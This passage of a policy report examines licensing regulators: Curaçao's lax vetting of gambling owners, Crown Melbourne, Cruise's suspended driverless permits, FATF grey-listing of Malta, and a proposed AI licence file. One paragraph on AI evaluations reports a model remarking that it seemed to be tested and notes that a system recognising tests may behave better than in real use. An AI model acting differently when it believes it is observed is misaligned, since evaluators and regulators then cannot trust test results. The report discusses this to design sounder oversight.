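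Strong legal protection for a regulator's independence doesn't settle arguments over who is appointed to run it, as Ireland shows. In September 2025 the Irish government named Niamh Sweeney as one of three data protection commissioners. She had been a lobbyist for Facebook in Ireland and later for WhatsApp, both owned by Meta, which the Irish commission supervises on behalf of most of the EU. The commission's work also covers AI. In 2024 it got Meta to pause plans to train models on Europeans' posts, and in 2025 it let a revised plan go ahead.

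Privacy groups objected, and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to the European Commission in October 2025 about both her past work and the way the state had chosen her. Politico had reported that the selection panel included a lawyer whose firm works for large technology companies. The government replied that the state's recruitment service had run an open competition and recommended her on merit. The European Commission said appointments were a matter for member states.

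Both sides have a point. Sweeney had left Meta several years earlier, and a commission that deals with technology companies needs people who understand them. She is one of three commissioners, so the other two could decide cases in which she had a conflict. But an open competition shows only that the government followed a procedure, which can't reassure people who suspect that the panel shared the industry's outlook. The commission could answer more of the criticism by publishing which Meta cases she stays out of, and for how long.

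## Vetting applicants, refusing and revoking licences

Even a regulator that is well protected by law from political and financial pressure has to turn down particular companies. Its staff need to find out who owns and controls each applicant, where its money comes from, whether it can pay what it will owe its customers, and whether its product works as described. They need the answers before they grant a licence, because an applicant that is slow to respond delays its own income. Once it is trading, it loses nothing by failing to respond unless the regulator is prepared to act against a company that pays fees and perhaps employs people.

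A little arithmetic shows how much the timing matters. Suppose an honest answer would cost the company an amount c, perhaps because it would have to name an owner who prefers to stay hidden. The licence is worth V, and p is the chance that the company loses it by staying silent. The company answers when

p × V > c

Suppose a licence is worth €50 million to a company, and answering the regulator's request for a document would cost it €5 million. The company will answer if the chance of ending up without a licence otherwise is above 10%. Before approval, that chance should be close to 100%, because the regulator only has to do nothing. After approval, the regulator would have to close a working business over a missing document. A regulator that has never done so will struggle to convince anyone that the chance is as high as 10%.

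Publicatieblad's *Landsverordening op de kansspelen* (2024), the official text of Curaçao's gambling law, sets out very different procedures for dropping an incomplete application and revoking a licence. If an applicant hasn't sent its documents within four weeks of a reminder (eight at most), the regulator stops processing the application. To revoke a licence, the regulator must announce its intention, give the company two weeks to respond and then decide within six weeks. It must take the same steps to suspend a licence, which it can do for at most six months. These protections are reasonable, since a company that has invested because it had a licence shouldn't lose it over a rumour. But they shift the burden of proof from the company to the regulator once a licence is granted.

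### Curaçao's old and new laws

Under Curaçao's old system, the four private holders of master licences vetted applicants. They could sell sub-licences and also run their own gambling sites. The justice ministry issued master licences for five years at a time under the 1993 ordinance, and in theory anyone could apply for one, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Curaçao Gaming Authority Allows Operators to Continue Under Provisional Licences* (2025). Sources told Menary and Kunti that more than 10,000 web domains were linked to the old licences in 2021.

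Those four companies earned money only from the operators they accepted. If a sub-licensee cheated its players, the island's reputation suffered as well as the companies'. The master licensee collected the revenue (B in the rule for granting licences) while the island bore much of the loss (L), so the master licensee had even less reason to refuse an applicant than the government would have had.

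The law of December 2024, which the Netherlands had pressed for, ended sub-licensing. The regulator must now revoke the licence of any company that transfers it or lets another company use it. It must refuse an applicant if it can't establish the identity, existence and involvement of every beneficial owner, defined in the law as anyone with more than 10%. It must also refuse if the source of the money is unclear, if the applicant owes taxes, or if the applicant has too little cash to pay the prizes it can expect to owe.

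The new procedure also puts these checks in a sensible order. The first stage covers the company's finances and the integrity of the people behind it, and only applicants who pass go on to the second, which covers everything else. During the second stage, the regulator may issue a provisional licence unless a compulsory ground for refusal applies.

The law has some gaps. A conviction for fraud or money laundering in the past eight years rules out anyone who sets the company's policy or owns more than 25% of it, so a convicted silent partner with 20% isn't automatically excluded. The regulator could still refuse such an applicant. If a foreign authority has made a final ruling that a licensee is breaking that country's gambling law, the regulator may revoke the licence but doesn't have to.

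### A year of provisional licences

Most of Curaçao's licensees never had to pass these two stages before trading. Companies that already held a licence to run their own sites when the law took effect on 24 December 2024 automatically received a six-month provisional licence. Companies with pending applications also received one if they later succeeded under the old rules. iGB Affiliate's *Curaçao* had earlier reported that the old regulator would start licensing operators directly from September 2023 and that those licences would convert automatically once the new law was in force.

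In June 2025 the regulator extended the provisional licences to 24 December. Curaçao Gaming Authority's *Announcement re* (2025) said the regulator had already contacted the operators whose licences it would not extend, and that operators who had heard nothing could consider theirs extended. In October it set a final deadline of the end of that month for missing documents and ruled out any extension past 24 December, according to a trust company's notice, IGA Group's *Curaçao Gaming Authority Sets Final Deadline for LOK Compliance Submissions* (2025) (LOK is the new law's Dutch abbreviation). On 23 December it told a group of operators that they could keep operating because it hadn't finished checking the large amount of information they had sent. Curaçao Chronicle notes that the law allows only one six-month extension.

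By then the regulator had granted 604 provisional licences and rejected 139 applications, about 19% of the total, according to its press release in Curaçao Chronicle's *1 Year of the LOK* (2025). It had received 37 applications under the new law, so at most 37 companies had gone through the full procedure, while hundreds of others were already trading and waiting for the regulator to check them. It had hired ten people to do this work and certified two laboratories to test whether games were fair.

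The 139 rejections count in the regulator's favour. But the press release gives no breakdown of the reasons, and it is much easier to reject an incomplete application than one from a large company with good lawyers and unclear ownership.

An expiry date is meant to keep a company under pressure after approval, because the company loses its licence unless it satisfies the regulator in time. In Curaçao that pressure disappeared when the regulator fell behind, at a time when it also had no board. It would have been fairer to treat delays caused by the regulator differently from delays caused by companies. A company that had answered every question could have kept trading while the regulator caught up. A company that had not answered questions about its owners could have lost its provisional licence on the date the law set.

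### The Casino Secrets investigation

In September 2026 the Dutch investigative platform Follow the Money published "Casino Secrets", an investigation with media partners in Norway, Sweden, Germany and Austria. Documents obtained through unauthorised access to the regulator's records allowed the reporters to identify about 800 owners of nearly 650 licensed companies, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Massive Leak Exposes Owners Behind Hundreds of Curaçao-Licensed Gambling Companies*. The reporters verified 897 ownership records by hand, covering 767 people.

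Curaçao Chronicle's *Investigation* found the same pattern in dozens of applications. The regulator's own assessors raised a potentially serious question, the company gave a vague or partial answer, and the final recommendation was still that the regulator could grant the licence. Some approvals were conditional on further information that never came. In several files the assessors couldn't tell how an owner had become rich. In others the declared owner seemed to have too little money to own such a business, which suggested that the real owner might be somebody else.

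The company behind Stake, one of the world's best-known crypto casinos, declared Mladen Vuckovic as its owner when it applied for a Curaçao licence. He reported assets of more than $1 billion in 2024. The application did not name Stake's publicly known founders, the Australians Ed Craven and Bijan Tehrani, but officials noticed that the company had made loans and payments of tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars to people and businesses associated with them. According to Curaçao Chronicle's *Stake Received Curaçao License Despite Regulator’s Questions About Who Really Owned Company*, officials doubted that Vuckovic was the only owner, but the regulator still granted the licence.

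The payments show that the regulator had a specific question about a specific owner and approved the application without an answer. They don't prove that the founders own the company, since a business can lend money to its founders for other reasons. Marcel Pheijffer, a professor of forensic accountancy at Nyenrode Business University in the Netherlands, reviewed the recommendation for Follow the Money and called the decision "incomprehensible". Jan van Koningsveld, an expert on offshore finance, thought the doubts didn't oblige the regulator to reject Stake, but that it should have investigated in depth and kept a close watch afterwards.

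The assessors suspected that 1xBet, a large betting company, had "multiple owners" and asked about its links to three Russians publicly associated with it. The regulator issued the licence in 2024 before the answers arrived, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Gambling Leak Puts Curaçao Finance Ministry’s Role in Licensing Transition Under Spotlight*. The new law was in force for only the last eight days of that year, so its duty to refuse probably didn't apply yet when the regulator licensed 1xBet. The regulator had a chance to reconsider in June 2025, when it decided which provisional licences to extend.

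A later, less famous case shows more about how the vetting worked. US authorities had investigated one owner of Blaze, a gambling site popular in Brazil, for money laundering. They closed the case in 2020 and he recovered the cash that police had seized, so he might well have passed a proper check. But according to Curaçao Chronicle's *Follow the Money Exposes Serious Questions About Curaçao Gaming Authority's Screening*, the regulator said it couldn't examine some of the court documents because they required payment or a subscription. The company's local trust office then said that the case concerned a different man with the same name, and the regulator accepted this while it waited for supporting documents.

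Follow the Money compared birth dates and addresses and concluded that it was the same man. American federal court records usually cost ten cents a page, capped at three dollars for most documents, which is very little compared with the fee each licensee pays the regulator. The trust office had an obvious interest in the answer because it represented at least 65 licensed companies at the end of 2025.

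The reporters probably picked the most striking files, so their work doesn't show what share of all licences had such problems. But the regulator didn't dispute that it had issued licences while questions about ownership were unresolved.

Fees from Stake and 1xBet are unlikely to explain the leniency, because under Curaçao's flat fee they pay no more than the smallest licensee. The regulator may have worried that refusing a famous company would drive others away. Curaçao Chronicle's *Curaçao's New Gaming Law Faces Competition as Some LATAM Operators Look Elsewhere* (July 2026) summarised an industry analysis which found that the stricter rules had already led some operators to consider other jurisdictions. But the same leniency appeared in dozens of files, which suggests that approving applicants first and asking questions later had become routine.

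### Whether a transition is a good excuse

The regulator defended itself by saying that the industry was moving from one system to another. It told Follow the Money that the authorities, under the responsibility of the finance minister, had decided against introducing every new requirement at once. Its principle was not to refuse a licence or stop an existing business each time a question came up. Pheijffer answered that a transition doesn't justify this, because a regulator should investigate first and act afterwards. He said the Dutch system would not allow it. In Curaçao Chronicle's *Experts Warn Hidden Gambling Ownership Could Expose Curaçao to Money Laundering*, he also called it "remarkable" that the regulator kept granting licences before it had information that it considered important.

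The regulator has a point about existing businesses, because closing hundreds of casinos in one week would have left players trying to recover their balances from companies with no income. Some requirements also take time to meet. A company may need months to hire local staff, and the law allows for this by requiring one local key employee in the first four years and three from the fifth.

But a company's owners already know who they are, so it doesn't need a transition period to identify them. If it needs a year to document its ownership, that is a reason for suspicion. The law has a grace period for local staff but no comparable one for identifying owners, although its automatic licences had much the same effect. Pheijffer's argument is therefore stronger on ownership and the source of funds, the issues in the cases the reporters described.

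The reference to the finance minister also raises a question about the regulator's independence. Half of each licensee's annual fee goes to the treasury, so the minister responsible for the phasing-in also had an interest in keeping the licensees. The law lets the minister grant relief to companies or groups of companies when applying it would be seriously unfair to them, and the regulator must carry out the minister's decision. It is unclear whether any minister used this power here. Curaçao Chronicle asked what instructions the ministry had given, which requirements it had let companies postpone, and whether existing licensees got easier terms than new applicants, but found no answers in the material it had.

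The regulator kept adding licences despite the investigation. *Curaçao Keeps Licensing Without Its Portal* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that it was still doing so in mid-October 2026, a week after closing its application portal. The interim rules for applications, due by 9 October, had not appeared.

### Crown Melbourne, too important to close

A regulator may find out everything it needs to know and still be unwilling to revoke a licence. This happened in the Australian state of Victoria, which is not a licensing hub, but where more than 11,000 people worked at the Crown Melbourne casino complex. The state's gambling regulator reviewed the licensee, Crown, every few years and in 2018 again found it suitable to hold its licence. In 2019 journalists reported on Crown's dealings with organisers of gambling trips from China, and New South Wales, Victoria and Western Australia then held inquiries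 into the company.

In October 2021 a royal commission under Ray Finkelstein, a former federal judge, found Crown Melbourne unsuitable to hold its casino licence. The casino had helped customers disguise gambling money as hotel charges, underpaid its casino tax and let people with obvious gambling problems play on for very long periods. Finkelstein nevertheless recommended against cancelling the licence immediately, because that would hurt the state's economy and many people who had done nothing wrong. The casino stayed open for two years under a special manager, who could inspect anything and overrule the board.

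The government also arranged for Crown to lose its licence automatically at the end of the period unless a new regulator was clearly satisfied that the company had become suitable again. Crown therefore had to prove its suitability, much as an applicant does. Parliament raised the maximum fine from A$1 million to A$100 million, and in 2022 the new regulator fined Crown A$80 million and then A$120 million. In March 2024, 29 months after the commission's findings became public, the regulator decided that Crown could keep its licence. By then the company had a new owner, the American investment firm Blackstone, and largely new management.

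Critics can fairly say that Crown was never in much danger of closing. If a casino can break the law for years and keep its licence because it employs so many people, others will learn that size protects them. Yet the supervision seems to have changed the company more than the earlier reviews did, and the automatic deadline gave the regulator a stronger position than Curaçao's regulator had. The deadline was also more credible because a public inquiry had set out the evidence, so a regulator that cleared Crown too easily would have had to explain why.

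New South Wales treated the same company very differently. Crown had built a new casino in Sydney and was about to open it when the state's inquiry heard the evidence against the company. The state's regulator stopped the opening in November 2020, and the inquiry found Crown unsuitable in February 2021. Crown could open its hotel and restaurants, but the gambling floors stayed shut until August 2022. Nobody yet worked at the tables, and the state didn't yet depend on the tax. The laws and inquiries differed, so this isn't a clean experiment, but it is about as close as one gets to seeing how the same applicant is treated before and after it starts trading.

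### Cruise and California's driverless permits

California acted much faster against Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the state's DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing with immediate effect. Two months earlier, another state agency had allowed the company to charge for rides across the city at any hour.

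The DMV's main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Officials said the company had at first shown them video that ended before the dragging, while Cruise said it had shown them the full video. A law firm that investigated for Cruise concluded that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor internet connection and then hadn't mentioned the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted in a federal case that it had submitted a false report about the crash.

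Cruise never got its driverless permits back. It withdrew its driverless cars nationwide within days of the suspension, cut about 900 jobs that December, and lost General Motors' funding for its taxis a year later. Waymo kept running driverless taxis in California, and by autumn 2026 four companies held deployment permits. The April 2026 rules also gave the DMV milder measures than suspension, such as limiting a company's roads, speeds or number of cars. In November it used such a limit to keep Waymo off the freeways.

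California could suspend Cruise comparatively easily. The people at risk lived in the state, and passengers could take a Waymo or an ordinary taxi the same evening. Cruise employed thousands of people, many of them in San Francisco, but the state's budget hardly depended on it. The DMV could also see the danger on video. Suspending Waymo would be harder, because it runs a larger service than Cruise ever did and has fewer rivals that could replace it. So far the DMV has restricted Waymo but left its permit in place. That may be a proportionate response, since the freeway incidents were less serious than the Cruise crash, but it would be hard to distinguish from caution about a licensee that many people now rely on.

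The comparison suggests that a regulator's power to revoke an AI system's licence depends heavily on whether customers have an alternative. Suppose, using invented figures, that stopping a licensed system costs the public €2 million a day until its customers have a replacement, while leaving it running creates a 20% chance of €100 million in harm, or €20 million on average. If customers need 60 days to switch, stopping the system costs €120 million, and a sensible regulator would leave it running. If they need five days, stopping it costs €10 million, and the regulator should act, even though the system is no more dangerous than in the first case. An application to deploy an AI system should therefore include a plan for withdrawing it.

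### What an AI licence file should contain

The draft below applies these lessons to an AI deployment licence. No licensing hub for AI exists, so the draft is inferred from the regulation of casinos, banks, medical devices and driverless cars. Everything in the second column must be complete before approval.

| Item | Complete before approval | May follow afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Owners and control | Everyone with more than 10% or with power over decisions; the source of the money; the developer of the underlying model | Notice of small changes in shareholding |
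| Safety evaluations | Results for the version the company will deploy; who ran the tests, who paid, and what access they had | Repeat tests and data from actual use |
| Permitted uses | The uses, types of customer and countries covered; the technical limits that enforce them | Applications to add uses |
| Incident reporting | A tested reporting channel, named staff and a system for keeping records | The reports themselves |
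| Changes | A list of changes that need fresh approval, and agreed tests for the rest | Notices of routine changes |
| Continuity | A rehearsed plan for withdrawing the system, with money set aside for it | Yearly rehearsals |

A company could still open a local office, hire local staff or train its employees after approval. If the regulator lets a company defer any other requirement, the licence should lapse on a fixed date unless the company has met it by then, and the public register should show the requirement and the date.

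**Owners.** Checking an AI company's shareholders only partly shows who controls its product. Many companies build their AI products on another developer's model, which that developer can change or withdraw. The owner of a hiring tool might pass every check and still have little control over how the tool behaves. The application file therefore needs to name the model's developer and include the contract terms on updates, much as Curaçao's assessors needed to know who was behind Stake's declared owner.

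The regulator has to know that the safety evaluators tested the system the public will get. In April 2025 Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 model to LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and it ranked second, but Meta released a different version to the public. LMArena changed its policies after complaints. Results can be misleading even when evaluators test the right version. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that someone seemed to be testing it, and a system that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. The file should include the tests the system failed and an account of how hard the evaluators tried to make it misbehave.

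Evaluators whom the applicant chooses and pays have a reason to please it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. An AI regulator could copy the arrangement by choosing the evaluator itself and charging the applicant. However, pollution is easier to measure than an AI system's safety, and a small number of evaluators would make random assignment harder.

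An AI licence should list the countries and uses it covers, and the company should show before approval that it can block all others. A licence for a tool that drafts job advertisements, for example, shouldn't let the company use it to rank applicants. Curaçao shows the risk of being vague about where a licensee may operate. Its rules require gambling operators to obey the laws of the countries they serve, but Menary and Kunti found the licensee LineBet advertising at a London trade fair in 2026 for traffic from 24 countries, including Iran.

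Curaçao's law requires licensees to report security breaches, system failures and fraud within 24 hours. The EU's AI Act generally allows up to 15 days to report a serious incident, ten if someone has died, and two if the incident is widespread or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. A workable rule for AI licensees might require a short notice within a day and a fuller report later. In light of the Cruise case, the licence should also require the company to hand over complete records, and a misleading report should be a ground for suspension even if the incident was minor.

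Gambling companies in Curaçao report changes to their operating manual twice a year, by 15 January and 15 June, so the regulator may learn of a change almost seven months late. That schedule would be too slow for software that changes every week. But requiring fresh approval for every update would delay security fixes and overwhelm the regulator with applications.

The US Food and Drug Administration has a useful compromise for medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan describing future changes and how it will test them, and the agency approves the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, but significant changes outside the plan need new approval. An AI licence could always require new approval for a change of underlying model, a new group of affected people, the removal of a safeguard, or new powers to act,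 such as making payments.

For continuity, the plan should say how long customers would need to switch, who would run the system meanwhile, and how customers would get their data out. For a hospital or a benefits office, it should also describe how staff would work without the system. Curaçao's law gives players a modest version of this protection. It provides for a guarantee fund to cover their balances and lets the regulator attach conditions to a revocation to protect them, though an AI company's customers may need a working service more than a refund.

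Even a voluntary withdrawal can meet resistance. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. If a regulator withdrew a popular system, it and its minister would probably hear similar complaints.

Experience with banks suggests that regulators should require a plan for a firm's failure before it starts operating. After the 2008 crisis, American law required large banks to write "living wills" explaining how they could fail without a public rescue. These banks were already operating, and they submitted the first plans in 2012. In April 2016 regulators still rejected the plans of five of the largest, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, as not credible or unable to support an orderly bankruptcy. All five continued to operate while they rewrote their plans.

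## Review by other countries' regulators

Curaçao's assessors put their doubts about Stake's owners in writing, but the public learned of those doubts only because journalists obtained the files. Peer review would give outsiders a legitimate way to inspect a regulator's work. The reviewers are regulators or experts from other countries, who report on what they find and don't depend on the hub's ministers for their jobs or on its licensees for their budgets. Gambling regulators have no comparable system of their own. The closest equivalent checks countries' defences against money laundering, and it covers online casinos as well as banks.

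### How a mutual evaluation works

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has 40 rules, called Recommendations, on matters such as identifying customers, reporting suspicious payments and recording who owns companies. Its members evaluate each other, and regional bodies evaluate most other countries. Moneyval, a committee of the Council of Europe, evaluates Malta, Gibraltar and the Isle of Man. The Caribbean Financial Action Task Force (CFATF) evaluates Curaçao.

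The first part of an evaluation covers technical compliance. The country sends in its laws, and a team of officials from other countries, usually including financial supervisors and prosecutors, grades it on each of the 40 rules as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. A country could do well on this part just by copying good laws, so under a method the FATF adopted in 2013 the team also judges whether the laws work. It rates the country's effectiveness on 11 outcomes, such as supervision and confiscation, as high, substantial, moderate or low. To do this, the team visits for about two weeks, interviews officials and companies, and asks for evidence such as numbers of inspections and convictions.

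The country comments on a draft, and then all the body's members meet to debate the ratings and adopt the report. Afterwards the country has to report back on its weak points. Reviewers can raise its technical ratings as it changes its laws, but they don't reassess effectiveness in these follow-up reports.

Bad enough results start a second process. In the round of evaluations that covered these four hubs, one trigger was a low or moderate rating on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, with at least two rated low. The FATF's review group then takes up the case, and the country has a year to improve. If it doesn't improve enough, the FATF agrees an action plan with the government and puts the country on the grey list. According to *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2021), the FATF doesn't ask for extra checks on business with listed countries, but encourages other countries to consider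 the listing when they assess risk. To get off the list, a country has to complete its plan and then host another team, which checks that the reforms are real and likely to last.

### Malta's year on the grey list

Moneyval's team visited Malta from 5 to 16 November 2018. The table shows Malta's ratings, from the summary the Council of Europe published in 2019, alongside Curaçao's, from FATF's *Curaçao's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2025).

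| Outcome | Malta, 2019 | Curaçao, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of risks, and coordination | Moderate | Moderate |
| International cooperation | Substantial | Substantial |
| Supervision | Low | Low |
| Precautions by companies | Moderate | Moderate |
| Transparency of company ownership | Moderate | Low |
| Use of financial intelligence | Moderate | Moderate |
| Prosecution of money laundering | Low | Moderate |
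| Confiscation | Low | Moderate |
| Prosecution of terrorist financing | Moderate | Moderate |
| Prevention of terrorist financing | Moderate | Low |
| Sanctions on weapons proliferation | Substantial | Low |

Malta's laws were much better than these ratings suggest, since they complied fully or largely with 31 of the 40 rules. The assessors complained that too few people were applying them. Supervisors lacked the staff for a financial sector of Malta's size. The financial regulator had licensed a bank with a single owner who had no track record in banking, and later had to take action against it. Online casinos were reporting suspicious customers, but the authorities paid too little attention to reports about people living abroad. One would expect this bias in a hub, although the assessors attributed most of the problem to limited resources and priorities.

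Malta fixed the laws within two years. The Council of Europe's *Malta* reports that on 27 May 2021 Moneyval found the country fully compliant with 12 rules and largely compliant with the other 28. The FATF still put Malta on its grey list a month later. The Malta Independent's *FATF highlights the three action points Malta needs to fulfill* (2021) reports that the FATF's president, Marcus Pleyer, explained that Moneyval's follow-up had checked only the laws, whereas the FATF had also looked at what happened "on the ground".

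The Basel Institute on Governance's *Jurisdiction briefing* cites Maltese media reports that the country was given 58 actions to complete and failed on three. The resulting plan required Malta to keep accurate records of company owners, penalise companies and professionals who got them wrong, and use financial intelligence against tax crime. None of this was specifically about gambling.

Malta doubled the resources of its business registry, which set out to inspect every registered company. The registry rejected about a fifth of applications to form new companies because the information on owners was incomplete. An FATF team visited in April 2022, and on 17 June the FATF took Malta off its grey list after just under a year. Yemen, by comparison, had been under monitoring since 2010. The FATF doesn't publish its reassessment of a country's effectiveness, so outsiders had to rely on its judgement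 that Malta had improved. The Basel Institute criticised this omission.

### Whether Malta's enforcement lasted

The Financial Intelligence Analysis Unit (FIAU), which enforces Malta's rules against money laundering, grew from 98 people in 2020 to 175 by the end of 2024. It carried out 55 inspections and other supervisory checks in 2018, 187 in 2024 (Abbas Shalan, 2025, *FIAU issued €504,730 administrative fines in 2024 during enforcement efforts*) and 150 in 2025.

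The FIAU's fines followed a different pattern. The figures below come from AML Intelligence (2025) for 2018; Malta Business Weekly's *FIAU issued fines totalling €12.4 million in 2021, notes courts overruling penalties*; MaltaToday's *€3.1 million in fines by FIAU throughout 2022*; MaltaToday's *FIAU annual report* for 2023 and 2024; and the FIAU's own *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

| Year | Fines, € million | Stage of the review |
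|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.99 | Moneyval's visit |
| 2021 | 12.4 | Grey-listed in June |
| 2022 | 3.1 | Off the list in June |
| 2023 | 3.2 | |
| 2024 | 0.75 | |
| 2025 | 1.34 | |

Fines in 2025 were 89% lower than in 2021. One crypto company paid €1.05 million of the 2025 total, and the only fine on a gambling company was €26,498.

The timing is consistent with Malta having been strict only while the FATF was watching, but there are other explanations. A few large cases can dominate a year's total. Companies may also have improved. The FIAU confirmed that, by the end of 2025, 19 companies, including five gambling companies, had carried out the remedies it had ordered. Moneyval had criticised the agency in 2019 for fining companies over particular breaches instead of making them fix their systems.

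The courts also made large fines harder to sustain. By the end of 2025 they had dealt with appeals against €13.1 million of fines and left €7.9 million in place. In 26 cases they agreed that the company had broken the rules but reduced the combined fines from €6.1 million to €1.5 million. Kenneth Farrugia, then the FIAU's director, complained that such cuts were taking enforcement "back to 2015", as ACAMS's *Malta's AML battle enters the courtroom* reported.

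In March 2023, in a case brought by a payments company, a civil court went further and held that the agency had no constitutional power to impose such fines. Vedrenne, in *Two Years After Exiting FATF Gray List, Malta's AML Backslide Accelerates*, counted seven defeats in a row for the agency, including one over a €390,000 fine on a gambling platform. MaltaToday's *Constitutional Court overturns decision on FIAU fines* reported that the Constitutional Court has since reversed that line of decisions. The court confirmed the agency's powers again in October 2025, but the fines have stayed low.

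The extra staff and inspections continued after the grey listing ended, but the large fines did not. Moneyval's next evaluation, tentatively set for 2028, should show whether the inspections are finding less wrongdoing or the agency has become more reluctant to punish it.

### Curaçao, Gibraltar and the Isle of Man

The CFATF's team visited Curaçao from 17 to 28 June 2024, and the CFATF adopted the report on 29 May 2025, according to Curaçao's Ministry of Finance. Like Malta, Curaçao had reasonable laws, complying fully or largely with 30 of the 40 rules. But the team rated four of the 11 outcomes low and six moderate, which is worse than the results that got Malta referred to the FATF's review group. The FATF doesn't pursue every country that crosses the threshold, because it prioritizes those with larger financial sectors.

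The assessors considered online gambling one of the riskiest parts of Curaçao's economy. Yet the regulator was still working out how to supervise it, according to Curaçao Chronicle's *CFATF Warned Curaçao's Online Gaming Supervision Was Not Yet Operational* (2026). Supervisors had carried out few inspections and imposed no fines during the review period. The visit took place six months before the new gambling law took effect, so the ratings don't show how well the Curaçao Gaming Authority has done since.

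The leaked licence files show that licences were approved despite unanswered questions about ownership, one of the outcomes the CFATF had rated low. The official reviewers had already found the general weakness, but a Norwegian or German gambler couldn't learn from their findings which casinos it affected.

Gibraltar joined the grey list on the day Malta left it. Its action plan required only that supervisors of businesses other than banks impose tougher penalties and that the authorities win more final confiscation orders. Comsure's *Malta is off the FATF grey list* (2022) reports that Pleyer named gambling operators among the businesses that needed attention and said supervisors weren't imposing sufficient fines. The FATF was criticising a hub's treatment of its main licensees much more directly than it had in Malta. It removed Gibraltar from the list in February 2024, after an inspection.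 The EU, which keeps its own list of high-risk countries, didn't remove Gibraltar until 2025.

Moneyval last published an evaluation of the Isle of Man in 2016. It found that the island investigated and prosecuted too little money laundering for a financial centre of its kind. The island has since tightened its laws and has never been on the grey list. Its next full inspection is due in 2026. If Moneyval takes as long over the report as it did for Malta, it will publish the results in 2027.

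### What a listing costs

Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold made the best-known estimate of the cost of grey listing in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper. They studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017 and used machine learning to choose which other economic influences to control for. They estimated that grey listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Foreign direct investment fell by 3.0% of GDP, purchases of shares and bonds by 2.9%, and other investment, mainly bank loans and deposits, by 3.6%.

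Those are very large effects, but they may not apply to Malta, a rich EU member that uses the euro. Countries also get listed when their institutions are in trouble, which can itself deter investors, and statistical controls may not fully remove that effect. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found a smaller effect in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), which used records of payments between banks. Listed countries received up to 7–10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent didn't change.

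Malta's economy grew in both 2021 and 2022, and its gambling industry didn't leave. But the country was recovering from the pandemic and might have grown faster without the listing. Fear of a listing may matter more to a hub's government than the eventual harm, since a minister in 2019 could not have known that Malta would be off the list within a year of being listed.

### Laws are easier to change than conduct

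Listing by the FATF does get governments to pass laws. Julia Morse showed in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than comparable unlisted ones. She attributes this mainly to banks and investors, who treat a listed country as riskier even though the FATF doesn't order them to.

The evidence that these reviews change conduct is weaker. According to FATF figures that CoinGeek reported, 76% of countries had put the rules into law satisfactorily by 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but only 21% were applying them effectively. The repeat of the shell-company experiment supports the same conclusion. Malta's business registry is a counterexample, because officials there did start rejecting applications. The FATF had told them exactly which practice to change and sent people to check.

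The FATF's standards cover money laundering and terrorist financing, so its reviews also leave out most of what can go wrong at a gambling company. An online casino could verify every customer, report every suspicious deposit and still let addicts lose their savings. Malta could therefore leave the grey list without any reviewer checking how its regulator handled players' complaints. A review of AI licensing that looked only at data security would likewise miss discrimination.

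### Whether small states get listed more easily

The FATF's critics say it is tougher on small and poor countries than on powerful ones. Its grey list of June 2021 seems to support them, since it included Malta, Barbados, the Cayman Islands and Mauritius but no member of the G7. The United States was not listed, even though five years earlier the FATF had rated it low on preventing the misuse of companies and found its rules on company ownership non-compliant, the worst possible grade. Malta has never received that grade on ownership, but it was listed partly because of its ownership records.

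The main reply is that the FATF looks at the whole set of ratings. Foreign assessors rated the United States high or substantial on eight of the 11 outcomes, including prosecution and confiscation, so it was far from the threshold. Malta did well on two. The FATF has also listed several of its own members, including Iceland in 2019, Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. In October 2024 it changed its rules to concentrate on richer countries and larger financial sectors, and to give the least developed countries more time.

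That answers the charge of simple favouritism, but powerful countries still have an advantage because they wrote the standards and the scoring. A country with a large police force and thousands of prosecutors will get good marks for enforcement even if it lets people form anonymous companies. Later events in the United States also show how little a reviewer can do about a powerful country. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to report their owners, and the FATF raised the American grade in 2024 because of that law. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all domestic companies from it. A small state that did this after leaving the grey list would have good reason to fear being put back on it.

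Because of this bias, a hub such as Malta faces more pressure than Delaware over the same fault. This is unfair, but the pressure is just as useful to the people whom lax Maltese supervision would hurt.

### ESMA reviews a Maltese crypto licence

A mutual evaluation covers a whole country, and its result rarely depends on a single licence. In 2025, however, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national financial regulators, examined a single licence.

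EU rules that let a crypto company licensed in one member state operate in all of them took full effect on 30 December 2024. The Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA) licensed the exchange OKX in January 2025 and had licensed four companies by 10 July, according to Cointelegraph's *Malta's MiCA licensing comes under scrutiny from EU regulator* (2025). Reuters reported in June that regulators elsewhere were uneasy about how quickly some countries were granting licences. In April, the board of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), on which the national regulators sit, had ordered a review of one Maltese licence, according to Hogan Lovells' *MiCA CASP authorisations ESMA recommendations in peer review report*.

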